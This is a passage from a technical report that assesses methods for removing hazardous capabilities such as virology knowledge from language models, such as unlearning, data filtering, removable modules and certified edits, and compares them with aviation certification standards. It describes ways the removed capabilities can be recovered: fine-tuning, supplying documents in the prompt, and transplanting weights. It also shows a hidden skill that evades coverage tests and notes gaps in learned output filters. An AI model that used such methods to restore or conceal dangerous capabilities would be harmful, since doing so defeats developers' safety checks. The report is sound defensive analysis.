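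A proof also needs an exact statement of what must not happen. The skills in these experiments have one, because a computer can decide whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks or whether a sum is correct. Nobody can write a formula for whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon, and experts might disagree about particular answers. Uddin and colleagues accept that their method can't be applied to real harms until somebody finds a way to decide such questions. A developer could instead prove that a second model, trained to recognise dangerous answers, would never flag the output. But that proof wouldn't rule out dangerous answers that the second model fails to recognise, and an attacker could look for them.

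Rounding is a smaller problem, though it could mislead a careless developer. Z3 calculates with exact fractions, while the running program rounds. In these small networks rounding changes the output by only about $10^{-13}$, and Uddin and colleagues proved several of their claims with a margin to allow for this. They also constructed a claim without any margin, which Z3 proved but the running program violated. A proof about a model released with 16-bit weights would have to use those weights and allow for larger rounding errors in the calculation.

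Even if proofs were easy to produce, each would still apply to only one set of weights. Fine-tuning or quantizing the model changes the weights, so the developer needs a new proof. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* illustrates this with two models that compute exactly the same function. Any proof about the outputs of one also holds for the other, but the same harmless update leaves one safe and makes the other dangerous.

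A proof over all inputs for one set of weights may be enough for a closed model that its provider never changes. If the weights are published, anyone can change them, so the developer would need a proof that covers every set of weights an attacker could reach. No such proof is possible without a limit on the attacker's effort, since anyone with enough virology texts and computing power can teach virology to a model that never knew it.

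## What must be missing and how much recovery is acceptable

Researchers who disagree about removal often mean different things when they say a capability is gone, so a model can meet one standard and fail another. Li and colleagues mainly want to stop people from getting hazardous answers out of a model. Jain and colleagues look at what the network can still compute internally. Researchers who filter training data want a model that never learned the material, and those who ask for proofs want a guarantee that no input produces the forbidden output.

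A model might lack any of three separate things: stored facts, such as which laboratory technique a particular paper used; the skill of using facts, for example to plan an experiment or work out why one failed; and the ability to act on information supplied in the prompt. Most of the biology experiments measured only stored facts.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, imagine a model that has to forget tigers. Even if it forgets them perfectly, it still knows what cats and stripes are. A user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove the idea of stripes, but the model needs it to understand zebras. A model that had never read about tigers could follow the same definition, so even exact unlearning doesn't prevent this.

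O'Brien and colleagues tested something similar on their filtered models. They had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers from the WMDP forget set. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without the abstract, but that non-experts would find hard without it and trivial with it. They tested each model both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it in the prompt ("open-book").

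The filtered models did well on the open-book test, like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking, including those that were also filtered, mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract. This makes sense because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of a subject wherever the text comes from. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including the combined ones.

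This report defines a capability by what a model can do when someone seriously tries to elicit it, which could include giving it a paper that contains the answer. But the open-book questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so a model that answers them gives its user almost nothing new. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can find harmful text with a web search tool, a person could use that tool directly.

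This reply is good for single facts but much weaker for tasks where the hard part is understanding the documents. Suppose a novice has forty specialist papers and can't follow them. A model that reads all forty, identifies where they conflict and adapts a method to the available equipment would help a great deal, even if it had stored none of the facts. The open-book test doesn't measure this help. A better test would compare novices who have only the documents with novices who also have the model.

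Shumailov and colleagues conclude that providers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs even after perfect unlearning. Filtering works only while the provider controls the model. For closed models, the ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users, which would avoid training a second model for them.

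Proud and Fram propose targeting the skill instead of the facts. Dangerous work in biology involves many connected steps, and they think disrupting the transitions between steps may do less damage than erasing facts that harmless work also needs. They haven't tested this yet.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

For stored facts, the obvious comparison is with the reference model, which shows how much a model can get right by guessing and by reasoning from other knowledge.

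Often there is no such comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other eukaryotes. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so it is hard to say how much of the lost capability came back.

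Even with a reference model, matching it may be impossible for some methods. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance between an unlearned model $\theta_u$ and a retrained one $\theta_{-f}$ by comparing their predictions on $m$ test inputs:

$$d(\theta_u, \theta_{-f}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|\text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_{-f}, x_i)\right\|^2$$

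Retrain equivalence holds if the distance between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set is below a chosen tolerance. Yu and colleagues consider *local* unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, in models trained in several stages, as most language models are. Two models trained on the same data in a different order can end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent then makes the two models diverge exponentially.

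A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose the forget set says that the weight $\theta$ should equal $y$, so the loss is $(\theta - y)^2$. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$\theta + 2\eta(\theta - y)$$

If two models start a distance $\Delta_0$ apart, subtracting one update from the other cancels $y$. After $t$ steps the distance is

$$\Delta_t = (1+2\eta)^t\,\Delta_0$$

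With the invented values $\eta = 0.05$ and $\Delta_0 = 0.01$, the distance after 50 steps is about 1.17, more than 100 times the initial distance. A single retrained model can't be close to both. The method also can't correct for the difference, because its only inputs are the forget set and the current weights, not the order in which the model learned.

The theorem by itself is not very surprising. Gradient ascent on this loss pushes almost any starting weight towards infinity, so two models trained this way for long enough will both end up far from the reference. The experiments on language models are more informative because they used short runs. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals, changing only where the refusals came in the order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals.

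The order made a large difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusals had come first in fine-tuning, but by only 2.9 if they had come last. In Llama-2-13B, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 12 percentage points after unlearning with one order and by 36 with another. In a smaller experiment with six orders, unlearning one wording of an unsafe answer left another wording intact in four orders and suppressed both in two. So the same procedure can produce shallow or deeper forgetting, depending on a training history that the developer may not know.

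This result doesn't cover methods that use retain data, which include RMU, KUDA, BLADE and most others that researchers have tried on hazardous knowledge. Nor does it cover certified unlearning or changes to training. Yu and colleagues describe three properties, of which a method can have at most two: working without the training history, using only the forget set, and matching the retrained model. Most developers would happily give up the restriction to the forget set.

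Outsiders may be unable to tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on particular records. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that different training data can produce practically the same weights, because different batches of examples can have almost the same average gradient. A company could therefore keep a model unchanged and produce a fake training log that omits the deleted records. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it ran a particular procedure, and only if auditors can inspect that procedure.

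Whether the same weights could have come from different training data matters more for privacy than for weapons. A model with the same weights is equally dangerous whether or not its training data included virology papers. But if both histories are possible, a regulator can't confirm a claim about data filtering by inspecting the finished weights.

### A test that the retrained model fails

Training a reference model for every removal is usually impractical for developers, so fixed pass marks would be convenient. Yang and Yeung (2026) tried such marks in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* and checked whether the retrained model itself would pass.

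They taught nine small language models two sets of made-up facts, one to forget and one to keep, and repeated this with different random seeds to get 45 cases. In each case they also trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to forget. To earn a certificate, an unlearned model had to meet three conditions:

- It must not find the forgotten facts, in new wordings, noticeably easier than made-up facts that it had never seen.
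- Its loss on the facts to keep must be at most 0.5, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 61%.
- After someone teaches it the forgotten facts again, it must differ from the original model by at most 0.5 on other text.

The reference model met the first condition in 43 of the 45 cases, the second in 11 and the third in 7. It met all three in only one case. The pass marks were too strict, since even the original model, which had learned the facts to keep and lost nothing, failed the second condition in 41 cases and the third in 31. It failed the second because it had never learned those facts well enough to pass, and the third because further training on facts it already knew was enough to change it.

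Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed thresholds with relative ones. An unlearned model had to come close to the reference model in what it had forgotten, and do almost as well as the original on the other two conditions. To decide how close it had to be, they rebuilt reference models with new random seeds and measured how much the copies differed. Of 820 unlearned models, 38 passed, and these covered 15 of the 45 cases.

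The relative version is fairer, but it makes a model easier to certify when its training is less repeatable, and it shouldn't. Retrained copies differed much more in the Qwen family than in the others, so Qwen models got the widest tolerance, and they account for 29 of the 38 passes. When Yang and Yeung applied the tightest tolerance to every family, only four models passed.

The result also depends on which questions the comparison uses. Some unlearned models matched the reference closely on the wordings used in training, but on new wordings their loss was still much lower for the forgotten facts than for facts they had never learned. The gap averaged 2.82, equivalent to about a 17-fold higher probability. A crude trick that subtracted 10 from the model's internal score for each forbidden answer passed every output test in 12 of the 45 cases, although all the knowledge was still in the weights.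 Yang and Yeung note that relearning would expose this trick immediately.

On TOFU, the first condition rejected every unlearned model. A model retrained without the forgotten authors has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, because it can predict much of the answers from the style of the remaining data. Truly unfamiliar questions give a loss of about 8. Even retraining therefore can't meet a standard that requires forgotten facts to be as hard to predict as unfamiliar ones.

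The same could happen with weapons knowledge. If a model can infer a dangerous fact from ordinary biology, the reference model can too. The unlearned model may then pass a relative standard, because it is no more capable than the reference. An absolute standard would fail both, which is the right result for someone deciding whether to release the model. The relative standard is better for judging whether an unlearning method worked.

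### Absent but easy to teach

The two standards can also differ on how fast a capability returns. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on web text with medical documents filtered out. For some models, it also took a gradient ascent step on a selection of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. It then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

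At the largest size, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with suppression added during training needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Applying RMU to the filtered model afterwards raised the figure only to 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression during training was threefold at the smallest size and increased with model size. Suppression made general text prediction only slightly worse, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

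A model that has never learned a subject is therefore not the hardest to teach. The suppressed model more than meets the definition of absence, even though it processed medical documents during training. Yet 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, and 2.09 million is about 0.01% of the text the model trained on. Both figures may be low partly because the unfiltered model learned from web pages, while the attacker's training text came from the same kind of papers as the test. Even so, a capability can be absent and still take little training to add.

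### Treating removal as a claim about cost

Since no change to the weights can stop an attacker from teaching the capability again, Proud and Fram ask how much a developer can raise the cost of recovery without destroying useful skills. Their criterion has two parts:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \leq \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\, f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\left(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\right) \leq \tau$$

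Under the first part, the edited model $\theta$ may lose at most $\epsilon$ of the original model's performance on other tasks. In the second, $\mathcal{A}(B)$ contains every attack that fits within a budget $B$, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the question formats, and $M_f$ is the model's score on the unwanted capability in format $f$. The function "cast" rounds the weights to the precision at which the model will run. The highest score over all attacks and formats must be at most $\tau$.

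Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer sets $\tau$ at 30% on a four-option virology test and $\epsilon$ at 2 percentage points. The edited model's general score drops from 70% to 69%, so it meets the first part. The virology scores are:

| Attack (invented figures) | Choose a letter | Answer yes or no to each option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens | 27% | 29% |
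| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 29% | 38% |

If the budget is 1 million tokens, the highest score is 29% and the model passes. If the budget is 10 million, the highest score is 38% and the model fails, although the average of all six scores is only 29.5%. A tester who asked only for letters would have passed the model at both budgets.

The choice of formats also determines what must be missing. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would fail if $\mathcal{F}$ includes open-book questions, but might pass if it includes only closed-book ones. A developer could probably satisfy almost anyone's definition of "gone" by choosing $\mathcal{F}$ and $B$ carefully, so both need to be set before testing. Xu and colleagues propose a similar rule in which developers declare the thresholds in advance. Their rule also covers other parts of the system that could restore the information, and requires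 the result to hold for a stated period after removal. If a required test is missing, the claim remains unsupported.

Nobody can compute the maximum in the formula exactly, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. O'Brien and colleagues point out that testing a model by attacking it gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

The criterion also doesn't account for where recovered knowledge came from. Proud and Fram erased facts from a 67-million-parameter model by resetting the numbers that represent particular names, which lowered its recall to 6%. When they copied in the corresponding numbers from other trained models, recall rose to 77–82%. But the same kind of transplant raised a model trained without those names from 3% to 60%, which means the transplanted numbers supplied much of the knowledge. The edit therefore shouldn't be blamed for the whole recovery, though an attacker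 ends up with a working model either way.

The main objection to a claim about cost is that costs fall. If an attack costs $100,000 today and the price halves every year (again, these numbers are invented), it will cost about $3,000 after five years, and the developer can't recall the released weights. Good training text may stay expensive for longer than computing, as O'Brien and colleagues hope, but its price might drop suddenly if a more capable open model could write it.

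A few years of protection may still be useful, provided the developer states how long it is meant to last. But making the capability harder to recover from this model achieves little if attackers can download another model that already has it.

### What would settle the disagreements

Settling the dispute over looking things up requires a trial with people. Novices could attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory-planning task with the relevant papers alone, the papers and a filtered model, or the papers and an unfiltered model. If both models helped equally, the facts removed by filtering would matter little once novices had the papers.

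To find out whether an unlearning method removes knowledge or hides it, researchers should repeat the relearning comparison with several reference models, because retrained models differ from each other. Shilov and colleagues made a small-scale comparison of this kind for SGTM, but nobody has done it for a leading model.

Developers could also test whether filtering keeps working as models improve by training filtered and unfiltered pairs at increasing sizes and checking whether the filtered ones start to infer the missing facts. To test claims about cost, independent testers could attack the same released weights every year and report the cheapest successful attack, including what they paid for data and expert help.

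No experiment can settle whether a proof is necessary, because that depends on how much risk people will accept. Random testing may be enough for many capabilities, but not for one where a single successful attack could kill many people.

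## Whether any current method would meet the avionics standard

The avionics standard requires more evidence the worse a failure could be. Helping someone build a biological weapon would surely count as catastrophic, so the fair comparison for a foundation model is with Level A, the strictest level. No current method meets that level for a foundation model, though some come much closer than others.

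Even a small network built for a single task would struggle to meet the standard at Level A. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept no learned component at Level A or B. They also describe a Collins Aerospace network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to show that it complies, but Collins had deliberately picked a Level D function, where a failure has only minor effects.

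### Tracing a capability to its source

Under DO-178C, developers must trace every requirement to code and every line of code to a requirement. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that this isn't possible for a neural network, because a trained network is one very long arithmetic expression and nobody can match its weights to requirements. The usual verification work therefore can't guarantee that the network has no unintended behavior.

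*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes linking the requirements to the training data instead of the weights, because the weights come from the data. A developer who wanted a model without virology could link that requirement to the documents that a filter removed. But this link works in only one direction. Although an engineer can trace any line of aircraft code to the requirement behind it, nobody can list every document that taught a model a given capability, so the developer can't show that the filter found them all.

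EASA is considering another substitute, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper. The developer would describe in detail the conditions in which the system may operate, and this description would serve as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers would show that an output arose within those conditions, not which requirement produced it. That makes sense for a camera that looks at runways, but a chatbot's users can type anything. A question about reconstructing a virus therefore falls within the declared conditions unless the provider can reliably exclude it, which is the original problem.

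### Why neuron coverage is no substitute for structural coverage

Structural coverage finds code that the requirements-based tests never ran. This doesn't work for a neural network, where a single test gives 100% coverage because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises every neuron to some degree.

*Neuron coverage* is meant to fix this by counting a neuron as covered only if its output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The measure is harder to satisfy, but it still doesn't reveal hidden functions.

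The tent-shaped function that Uddin and colleagues used to hide a skill shows why. Put the tent at 0.5, with a width of 0.01 on each side and a height of 1. With $s = x_0 - 0.5$, the network's output is

$$g_A = 100\,\rho(s+0.01) - 200\,\rho(s) + 100\,\rho(s-0.01) - 0.5$$

Each $\rho$ is one neuron, which is on when its value is positive. The skill works when the output is positive. Here are four tests:

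| Input $x_0$ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | Off | Off | Off | −0.5 |
| 0.491 | On | Off | Off | −0.4 |
| 0.509 | On | On | Off | −0.4 |
| 0.700 | On | On | On | −0.5 |

The last test alone turns on all three neurons and so reaches full neuron coverage. Together, the four tests cover every combination of on and off that this network can produce. The output is negative in all four, so the skill appears to be gone, but it still works for every input between 0.495 and 0.505. At 0.5, for example, the output is +0.5. The tests miss this because the output depends not only on which neurons are on, but also on how large each neuron's value is and what the other neurons add or subtract.

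Gaps in neuron coverage are also hard to interpret. When aircraft tests miss some code, engineers can work out whether a test or requirement is missing, or whether the code is extraneous or deactivated. A developer can't do this for a neuron that stays off through a million ordinary questions, because the neuron never traced to a requirement. There may not even be a gap, since a model probably uses many of the same neurons for dangerous and harmless biology.

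To match structural coverage, a developer would need to search systematically for capabilities that nobody specified. Audits attempt this, but they have no completion criterion comparable to having run every statement in a program. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, the auditors misjudged most of the models even after weeks of work.

### The mechanism and the ways it could fail

An aircraft developer has to identify the mechanism that keeps deactivated code off. For the wing heater, the mechanism was a pin, which engineers could describe completely and test by shorting.

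Refusal training provides no such part. The model learns to decline certain requests, but this tendency is stored in the same weights as the knowledge it is supposed to keep from being used. Unlearning does a little better. Engineers can observe RMU or circuit breaking distorting the activations, and they can identify the small matrices that BLADE adds, but they can't say which inputs will cause the distortion. With a removable module, the developer can identify the part and remove it. The certified edit to Uddin and colleagues' simplified transformer was just as specific, since it switched off one attention head and three neurons.

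The developer must then list the ways the capability could come back by accident. For a foundation model, these would include an unusually worded but innocent question, further training on harmless data, rounding the weights, a server that loads the wrong version, and a search tool that finds the missing text. Engineers could cause each one deliberately, just as they short the heater's pin.

Unlearning can fail such a test even without an attacker. Training on ten samples of ordinary biology restored most of what RMU had suppressed in Zephyr, so a provider could accidentally reactivate the capability while trying to improve the model's answers about photosynthesis. Data filtering did much better on a comparable test: training on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is good evidence against one kind of accident, but it doesn't rule out others, because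 documents the filter missed may have taught the model something the test questions didn't cover.

### Configuration control and independent review

Developers could meet the requirement for configuration control today. A model's weights are a file, so developers can record the file's digital fingerprint and check that every server runs the same version, a check Knight Capital failed to make.

Durand and colleagues list what a developer should record to make a training run repeatable, including the data, the starting weights, the random seeds, and the hardware and software versions. They argue that the finished model and a separate test set are enough for certification, because a regulator can use them to rebuild the model and check how well it performs. This is reasonable for a claim about performance, but a claim that a model never saw certain documents is about how it was trained, so the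 evidence must also include the training data.

The weights are also only part of the configuration. Hidden instructions, search tools, stored memories and filters affect the answers users get. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, under EASA's guidance, even moving a network to different hardware or software requires an analysis of which evidence still holds. Providers could do this for a language model, but a provider that changes its product every week would have to repeat a lot of work.

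Aviation also expects some of the checking to be independent of the developers. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep the test set so that developers never see it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) also keeps development and test data separate, because sharing them could bias the model or its examiners. The FAA sponsored this study but has not adopted it as policy. For an unwanted capability, the independent team should also choose the question formats and the attack budget, because a developer could pick ones that its model happens to pass.

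How much reviewers can confirm depends on the method. They can rerun a solver and check a proof themselves. They can attack an unlearned model, but failed attacks don't establish the developer's claim. For data filtering, they need trustworthy training records, because different training data can lead to practically the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues showed.

### The methods side by side

The table assumes a closed model whose provider controls the weights. "Small only" means that researchers have met the requirement in networks far smaller than any foundation model.

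| Requirement | Refusal training | Unlearning | Data filtering | Removable modules | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | No | No | To labelled documents | To labelled documents and a module | Small only |
| Coverage | No | No | No | No | Proof replaces it for the named skill; small only |
| Identifiable mechanism | No | Partly | Not needed if the capability is absent | Yes | Small only |
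| Proof against accidental activation | No | No | Partly | Partly | Small only |
| Configuration control | Yes | Yes | Yes, with data records | Yes, with data records | Yes, with a new proof after each change |
| Independent review | Of behavior | By attacking the model | Of training records | Of training records and the module | By rerunning the proof |

Certified edits score best in the table, but nobody can yet produce one for a useful language model. They also wouldn't fully replace structural coverage, which can expose code that the requirements never mentioned. A proof that one named skill is gone doesn't reveal other skills that nobody thought of.

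Among the methods that work at a useful size, removable modules come closest to meeting the standard. Their entry for accidental activation is only "partly" because removing a module guarantees that the module won't run, but the rest of the network may still have the knowledge. GRAM's shared weights, for example, also learned directly from some of the restricted text.

### Left out, switched off, or neither

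Data filtering resembles building the aircraft program without the heater function, so the developer doesn't need a switch to keep it off. But the result is harder to check in a model. An aircraft company can search the finished program for the heater code. A model's developer can search the training data but not the weights, and the filter will have missed something. A model might also infer a missing fact from the biology it did learn, whereas aircraft software can't rebuild a deleted function from the code around it.

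Removable modules are more like deactivated code. The virology module traces to a requirement, because approved laboratories are supposed to have it, and it should be off for everyone else. Setting its multiplier to zero is like leaving the heater's pin open. Deleting the module from the file is like building a separate version for the smaller aircraft, and is safer for the same reason. Under the aviation rules, the provider would also have to test the module while it is switched on.

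Refusal training fits neither description, because the knowledge is still in the model and no separate mechanism keeps it off. If no requirement calls for that knowledge, the nearest avionics term is extraneous code that can still run, like Power Peg on Knight Capital's servers. Under DO-178C, the developer would have to remove it. A developer could reply that the requirement is for a model that knows virology and declines to discuss it. That would make the knowledge traceable to a requirement, but the developer would still have to show that the refusals hold.

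Most unlearning methods fall between the last two. RMU was meant to remove knowledge but behaves more like a switch that turns it off, and a developer who described it that way would have to show that the switch stays off.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The rules on deactivated code are meant to prevent accidental activation. A pilot of the smaller aircraft has no reason to try to run a heater it doesn't have. But safeguards on weapons knowledge are meant to stop people who are trying hard to get it. A model that revealed its knowledge of virology only in response to a carefully designed prompt might pass every test for accidental activation and still be dangerous.

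Aviation research on neural networks mostly makes the same assumption. Paul and colleagues' runway system, for example, requires training data that includes all known "non-adversarial" variations of the input. That is sensible for a camera, which has to cope with fog and glare but rarely with deliberate attacks, whereas a chatbot's provider should expect attacks from some of its users.

A closed model behind access controls is still closer to the avionics case, because the provider fixes the configuration, as an aircraft company does. The provider would have to show that no prompt a user can send will activate the capability. This is more than DO-178C requires, but the claim would cover only one set of weights.

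When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can change the approved configuration. An equivalent aviation standard would require an aircraft company to show that a mechanic with the source code and unlimited time could not make the heater run. No aircraft company has to show that. Mechanics and inspectors protect the real aircraft, but nobody does the same for open models. Removing the material still helps, because an attacker then has to supply it. But the developer can claim only that recovering the capability takes substantial resources, not that the capability is deactivated.

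The standard may also be too strict in requiring the developer to account for every part of the program, since a claim about virology concerns only one capability. A method that fails on traceability may still have removed that capability. If a treated model relearned virology no faster than the reference model, that would be good evidence of absence, even though nobody could trace a single weight.

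However, the standard is strict for a good reason. Full coverage is meant to catch functions nobody thought to look for, and a foundation model has far more of those than an aircraft computer. For example, a developer who has shown that a model can't do virology hasn't shown whether it can do toxicology.

### Controls outside the model

If nobody can verify the inside of a network, engineers can try to contain its effects. Paul and colleagues do this for a hypothetical Level A system that steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. They use the Overarching Properties, an approach the FAA and NASA are considering for software that existing standards can't cover. The developer must show *intent* (the requirements capture what people want), *correctness* (the product meets them) and *innocuity* (any part the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect).

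Innocuity is the closest thing in aviation to a rule about unwanted capabilities. In ordinary code, engineers could review the parts that no requirement needs. Paul and colleagues accept that this is not always possible in a neural network, so in their approach engineers instead list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable effect. The engineers then write a requirement to deal with each one, either in the network component or in the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever that part does.

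In the runway system, a filter rejects images unlike those used in training. A network can still give a wrong position for a normal image, and it cannot detect the error itself. The design therefore uses three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight computer announces a failure when all three results disagree. The weak point is the list of possible failures, since, as Paul and colleagues concede, it is hard to prove that engineers have identified them all.

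*Safety nets* give a much stronger guarantee. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built them for two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by turning and one by climbing or descending. A table already exists with the right advice for every situation on a grid of distances, angles and speeds, but it is too large for current aircraft computers. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the table, ran them on every entry, and stored the entries the networks got wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it.

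The networks for turning advice matched the table at 99.65% of grid points on average, so each needed about 190 exceptions for its 53,792 points. The networks for climbing and descending matched it at 97.77%. With the exceptions listed, both systems agree with the table at every grid point. This would be true even with poor networks, but the list would be longer.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. An earlier version by other researchers checked whole regions between those points, which is safer if real measurements fall there, as the tent example shows. Alternatively, the system could first convert each measurement to a grid point.

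Nobody can build such a net for a chatbot, because it would need a table of acceptable answers for every possible prompt. Even the full version of the turning system would have about 1.2 billion situations in each of its parts.

The idea of surrounding an unverified network with simple, verifiable software does carry over. Paul and colleagues' approach allows this, applying existing standards to the conventional parts and the Overarching Properties to the network. Suppose a provider stores a virology module separately and loads it only for approved laboratories. A short conventional program could check the account and decide whether to load the module. Engineers could trace every line of that program, test every combination of its inputs, and prove that it never loads the module for anyone else. There is no obvious reason why this program couldn't meet DO-178C, even at Level A. That would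 show that the module stays off, but the provider would still need separate evidence about what the rest of the model knows.

Conventional software can also restrict a language model's output. If a company uses a model only to sort letters into ten categories, a few lines of code can discard every output except the ten labels. The model then can't output text about virology, even if its weights contain that knowledge. A determined user might still extract information a little at a time by making the labels stand for answers, so the provider would also have to limit who can send letters and how many they can send. For a narrow product, though, this is a real deactivation mechanism and probably the easiest one to verify.

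A general chatbot has to return free text, so its provider needs filters that classify text by its meaning. Those filters are usually neural networks themselves, with the same problems of traceability and coverage. They can stop many attacks, but aviation's partitioning rules require developers to prevent breaches, and nobody can show that a learned filter has no gaps. Adding a second filter helps less if both were trained on similar data, since the same unusual wording may get past both. Ariane 5's identical backup unit failed for a similar reason. The runway system can compare three measurements of one position, but there is no equally simple check on whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon.

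### What the new aviation rules cover

European regulators are writing rules for learned components. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them. Its guidance follows the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

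In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its non-binding concept paper on AI, and took comments until 12 August. It extends the paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. mefby reports that it also covers large language models and allows ready-made ones, with strict limits on how critical their function can be.

The technical standard equivalent to DO-178C would be ED-324, which the American body SAE will publish as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only Levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. They add that the FAA is uneasy about the draft's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about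 the finished model. The FAA's concern is justified for unwanted capabilities, because a well-documented process can still produce a model that has them.

None of the published accounts of these documents addresses capabilities that a pretrained model has but an aircraft doesn't need. In a summary for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what a system should not be used for, which covers its use but not its capabilities. Bezzecchi and colleagues list unintended behavior among the concerns behind ED-324, but they mean errors by a network that learned one task. Durand and colleagues want developers to keep version records for pretrained models from other companies, so that someone could reproduce the models. Christensen and colleagues' networks learned only collision advice. Innocuity comes closest, but Paul and colleagues developed their argument for networks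 that learn a single function from labelled examples.

A cockpit assistant built on a general language model could write sonnets, translate Korean and answer questions about viruses, and none of these abilities would trace to a requirement. If a company submitted one for certification and regulators applied DO-178C's definitions literally, they would have to call most of the model extraneous and ask the company to remove it.
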